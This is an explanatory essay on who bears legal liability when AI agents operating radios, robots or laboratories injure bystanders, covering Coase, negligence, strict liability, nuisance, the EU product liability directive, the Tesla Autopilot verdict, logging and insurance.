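In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) applied the argument to harm in general. In one example, a rancher's third steer would destroy $3 of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping the steer costs an extra $3. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the steer removed, so the rancher gives up that money by keeping it. The herd is the same size either way, and the law only determines who pays.

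That result requires bargaining to cost nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find the other party, negotiate and check that everyone keeps the agreement. Coase was sceptical of regulation but accepted that it could work better when the harm affects many people, as smoke does.

### One experiment and forty neighbours

Suppose an agent's radio experiment is worth €1,000 to its operator. Without shielding, it costs 40 neighbours €75 each in lost work, or €3,000 in total. Shielding costs €500 and prevents all of the harm.

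| Rule | What happens | Operator | Neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | The experiment runs unshielded | +€1,000 | −€3,000 | −€2,000 |
| Full liability | The operator buys shielding | +€500 | €0 | +€500 |
| Ban | No experiment | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| No liability, but the neighbours pay €600 for shielding | The experiment runs shielded | +€1,100 | −€600 | +€500 |

Under full liability, the operator chooses shielding because it is cheaper than €3,000 in compensation. A complete ban prevents the same harm but also loses the €500 net benefit. Banning only unshielded experiments would do as well as full liability. Bargaining achieves the same total, but the neighbours pay for their own protection.

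The bargain depends on the neighbours knowing whom to pay, and radio interference is hard to trace. Suppose a specialist with a directional detector would charge €400 to find the transmitter. That is a good price for the group, but no single neighbour would spend €400 to avoid losing €75. If they share the bill, each is better off leaving the other 39 to pay it. Organising the group adds another €2,400 if each neighbour spends two hours on it and their time is worth €30 an hour. With the specialist and the €600 payment, the bargain costs €3,400, which is more than the €3,000 of harm.

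Liability has a similar weakness. If the neighbours have a one-in-ten chance of tracing the source and winning compensation, the operator expects to pay only €300 and will not buy shielding. Shielding becomes worthwhile for the operator only when that chance exceeds one in six. A court could correct this by awarding ten times the damage, but courts rarely calculate damages that way, and a small operator might not be able to pay.

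### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the Wi-Fi test above the clinic goes wrong. The agent transmits at full power, a patient monitor loses its connection, an alarm fails to reach the nurse, and the patient is injured.

The patient would probably claim negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected harm:

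a precaution is due if *B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. If a €40 attenuator would have removed a one-in-1,000 chance of a €500,000 injury, it would have prevented €500 of expected harm, so omitting it looks negligent. Courts seldom have such exact figures, but they often reason this way.

The 40 neighbours are in a weaker position. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so people who lost only working time might recover nothing even if they identified the operator.

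Under strict liability, defendants pay even if they took reasonable care. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a reservoir owner had to pay after water flooded a neighbour's mine. US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The usual test is whether the activity is uncommon and remains highly dangerous even when everyone involved is careful. An agent-run laboratory working with explosives or a dangerous organism might meet this test, but a Wi-Fi test would not.

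Strict liability also discourages work that isn't worth the risk that remains after precautions. If an experiment is worth €10 to its operator but causes €20 of expected harm even when run carefully, an operator liable only for negligence will run it, and a strictly liable one will not.

Nuisance law protects the use of land against unreasonable interference, such as fumes, noise or vibration. A court can order the activity to stop, so it is useful against a laboratory whose exhaust keeps reaching the flat next door. It works poorly against radio interference. In *Broyde v. Gotham Tower* (1994), a US appeals court held that federal radio law displaced a nuisance claim over interference with home electronics. In *Hunter v Canary Wharf* (1997), Britain's House of Lords rejected a claim against a building that blocked television signals, although a court might treat a transmitter that emits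 interference differently. American neighbours can still complain to the FCC, but its fines go to the government.

Product liability, the fourth kind of claim, is against the maker of a defective product. It generally focuses on the product's safety, not the maker's conduct, although US courts often weigh a design's costs and benefits. Several parties could face claims over the patient's injury.

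| Party | Likeliest claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Negligence in setting the power or supervising the agent | Showing what reasonable supervision of an agent requires |
| Hardware maker | Product liability, if the adapter exceeded its power setting | The adapter may have worked as designed |
| Model developer | Product liability, or negligence in testing and warnings | The operator chose the tools and the limits |
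| Client | Negligence in choosing or instructing the tester | Clients seldom answer for an independent contractor's mistakes |

The operator is usually the easiest to hold responsible because it chose the equipment, place and time. It cannot shift liability to the AI agent as it might to a contractor, because an AI agent is not a legal person. A client who hires the operator as a contractor is usually not liable for the operator's negligence, but courts make exceptions for unusually dangerous work. The client could also be negligent itself if it insisted on a Saturday test knowing that the clinic was open.

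### When nobody can explain the agent's choice

If an operator argues that nobody could have foreseen the agent's command, courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Agents in Singapore have already transmitted at about 80 times the requested power, so an operator who connects one to a transmitter without a power limit can hardly call excess power unforeseeable. The argument is stronger if an agent combines two apparently harmless tools in a way no one had seen before.

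Proving that the model developer was at fault is harder. A rare bad command among millions of good ones does not show that the developer was careless. The patient would probably have to identify a test or safeguard that the developer should have used, without access to the developer's records.

Causation can be just as difficult to prove. An expert may be unable to reproduce the event because the same prompt can produce a different command the second time, and the developer may have already withdrawn the model. If 20 agents shared the channel, each operator could show that its own agent's signal alone was too weak to disconnect the monitor.

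Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable and what caused it, so a bystander may have trouble proving a claim.

### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text. Equipment already on the market by then generally stays under the old rules.

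The directive treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a radio agent for free is therefore probably exempt. A company that sells a product containing that agent is liable if the agent makes the product defective.

An operator may also count as a manufacturer. The definition includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and the first commercial use counts as putting it into service. A testing company that builds its own system from an agent, a radio and control software could well qualify. A company that substantially modifies a robot and puts it back into service could well qualify too, much as under the Machinery Regulation.

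A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. If the product is meant to prevent damage, as a command gate or an interlock sold as a safety device would be, courts must also consider any failure to do so.

The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely but would find excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability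 Directive*, a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on how they work.

A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. Showing that the defect appeared after sale is usually not a defense if the cause was a software update, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control.

Compensation covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, except property used only for professional purposes and data used professionally. The patient could claim for the injury, but the clinic could not claim for a ruined monitor. The 40 neighbours would get nothing for their lost working time, because a slow connection is not a listed type of damage.

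The directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and progress has been uneven. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated to August 2026) reports that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania have adopted such laws and that eight other countries have published bills. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the rules were due to apply (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so Austrian victims may have to rely on older law for a while.

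A separate 2022 proposal would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, including claims against operators who are not manufacturers, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right says the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However, the AI Act sets duties for companies without giving an injured bystander a right to compensation.

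### A US verdict

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no US federal statute on liability for physical harm by AI agents, and no US ruling on a language-model agent that injured someone through hardware. The closest prominent case concerns a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

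The Autopilot verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held partly liable even when a human was supposed to be supervising. The verdict does not bind other courts, and an agent may write new commands for each task, while Autopilot steers a car within a fixed design.

### Logs, reports and insurance

In the Florida case, Tesla had said it could not find key crash data, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. An operator's log should let an investigator trace an event from the agent's instructions to the person harmed.

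| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and scope | What the operator authorised |
| Each command and the gate's response | What the agent requested and what the gate allowed |
| Measured power, position, temperature or flow | What the equipment did |
| Readings at the physical boundary | What reached the bystander |
| Times from a shared clock | Which event came first |

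Suppose the test log shows a transmission at 10:14:05 and the clinic's monitor records a lost connection at 10:14:20. If the two clocks could differ by 30 seconds, the monitor may have lost its connection before the transmission. The measurements should come from instruments separate from the agent, and the log should be on a machine that the agent cannot alter.

Operators have a reason to keep poor records, because a good log may become evidence against them. The product liability directive's disclosure rule helps only if the evidence exists, so legislators also need to require logging. The Machinery Regulation's one-year retention period for certain safety data is probably too short, because the directive gives an injured person three years to sue. Those three years start when the person learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to sue usually ends ten years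 after the product's release.

Incident reports could reveal patterns that no single victim would notice. The EU has required reports of serious security incidents in digital products since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). But an agent can injure someone without any breach of security, so US drone rules are a better model. Pilots under Part 107 must report a serious injury, or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, within ten days. A similar rule for agents should include near misses, such as when someone switches off a robot just in time to prevent an injury.

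Insurance can pay victims whom the operator could not afford to compensate, but some policies exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One applies to bodily injury and property damage. It could rule out payment when an agent's model generated the harmful command, although a court might have to decide whether the injury arose from the AI or from the machine.

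Older exclusions may matter just as much. Standard US business policies exclude most releases of pollutants and many accidents involving aircraft, so a laboratory or drone operator may need separate cover whether or not it uses AI. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law could leave gaps in existing policies. An operator should get written confirmation that its policy covers the agent, the equipment and harm to third parties.

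### Compensation or limits in advance

Compensation cannot undo a death or recall an organism that has spread, and it fails when nobody can trace the source or the operator cannot pay. Suppose a start-up with €100,000 in assets plans an experiment with a 1% chance of causing €10 million of harm. The expected harm is €100,000, so a €20,000 interlock that removed the risk would be worth its cost overall. But the company can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only €1,000, and it has little financial reason to buy the interlock.

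Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer inspected the equipment and charged less for safer designs. EU law requires third-party insurance for drones of 20 kilograms or more. The product liability directive also lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. Such schemes pay victims but may do little to make operators more careful.

The main objection to limits set in advance is that they can block useful work. Coase warned that general regulations will sometimes apply where they are clearly inappropriate. If the €1,000 experiment moved to a farm where it would cost the neighbours only €200, running it unshielded would produce a net benefit of €800, but compulsory shielding would reduce that to at most €500. Approvals also cause delay, and a regulator may know less about the equipment than its operator does.

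A limit on what crosses the boundary avoids much of this waste. The farm could rely on distance to meet a limit on signal strength at the neighbour's wall, while the office would need shielding or a cable. Regulators should set such limits where harm would be irreversible, hard to trace or too large for the operator to compensate. They can rely more on liability for other harms. An operator that meets the limit should still be liable for some injuries. Under the EU directive, complying with the law protects a manufacturer from liability only if that compliance caused the defect.
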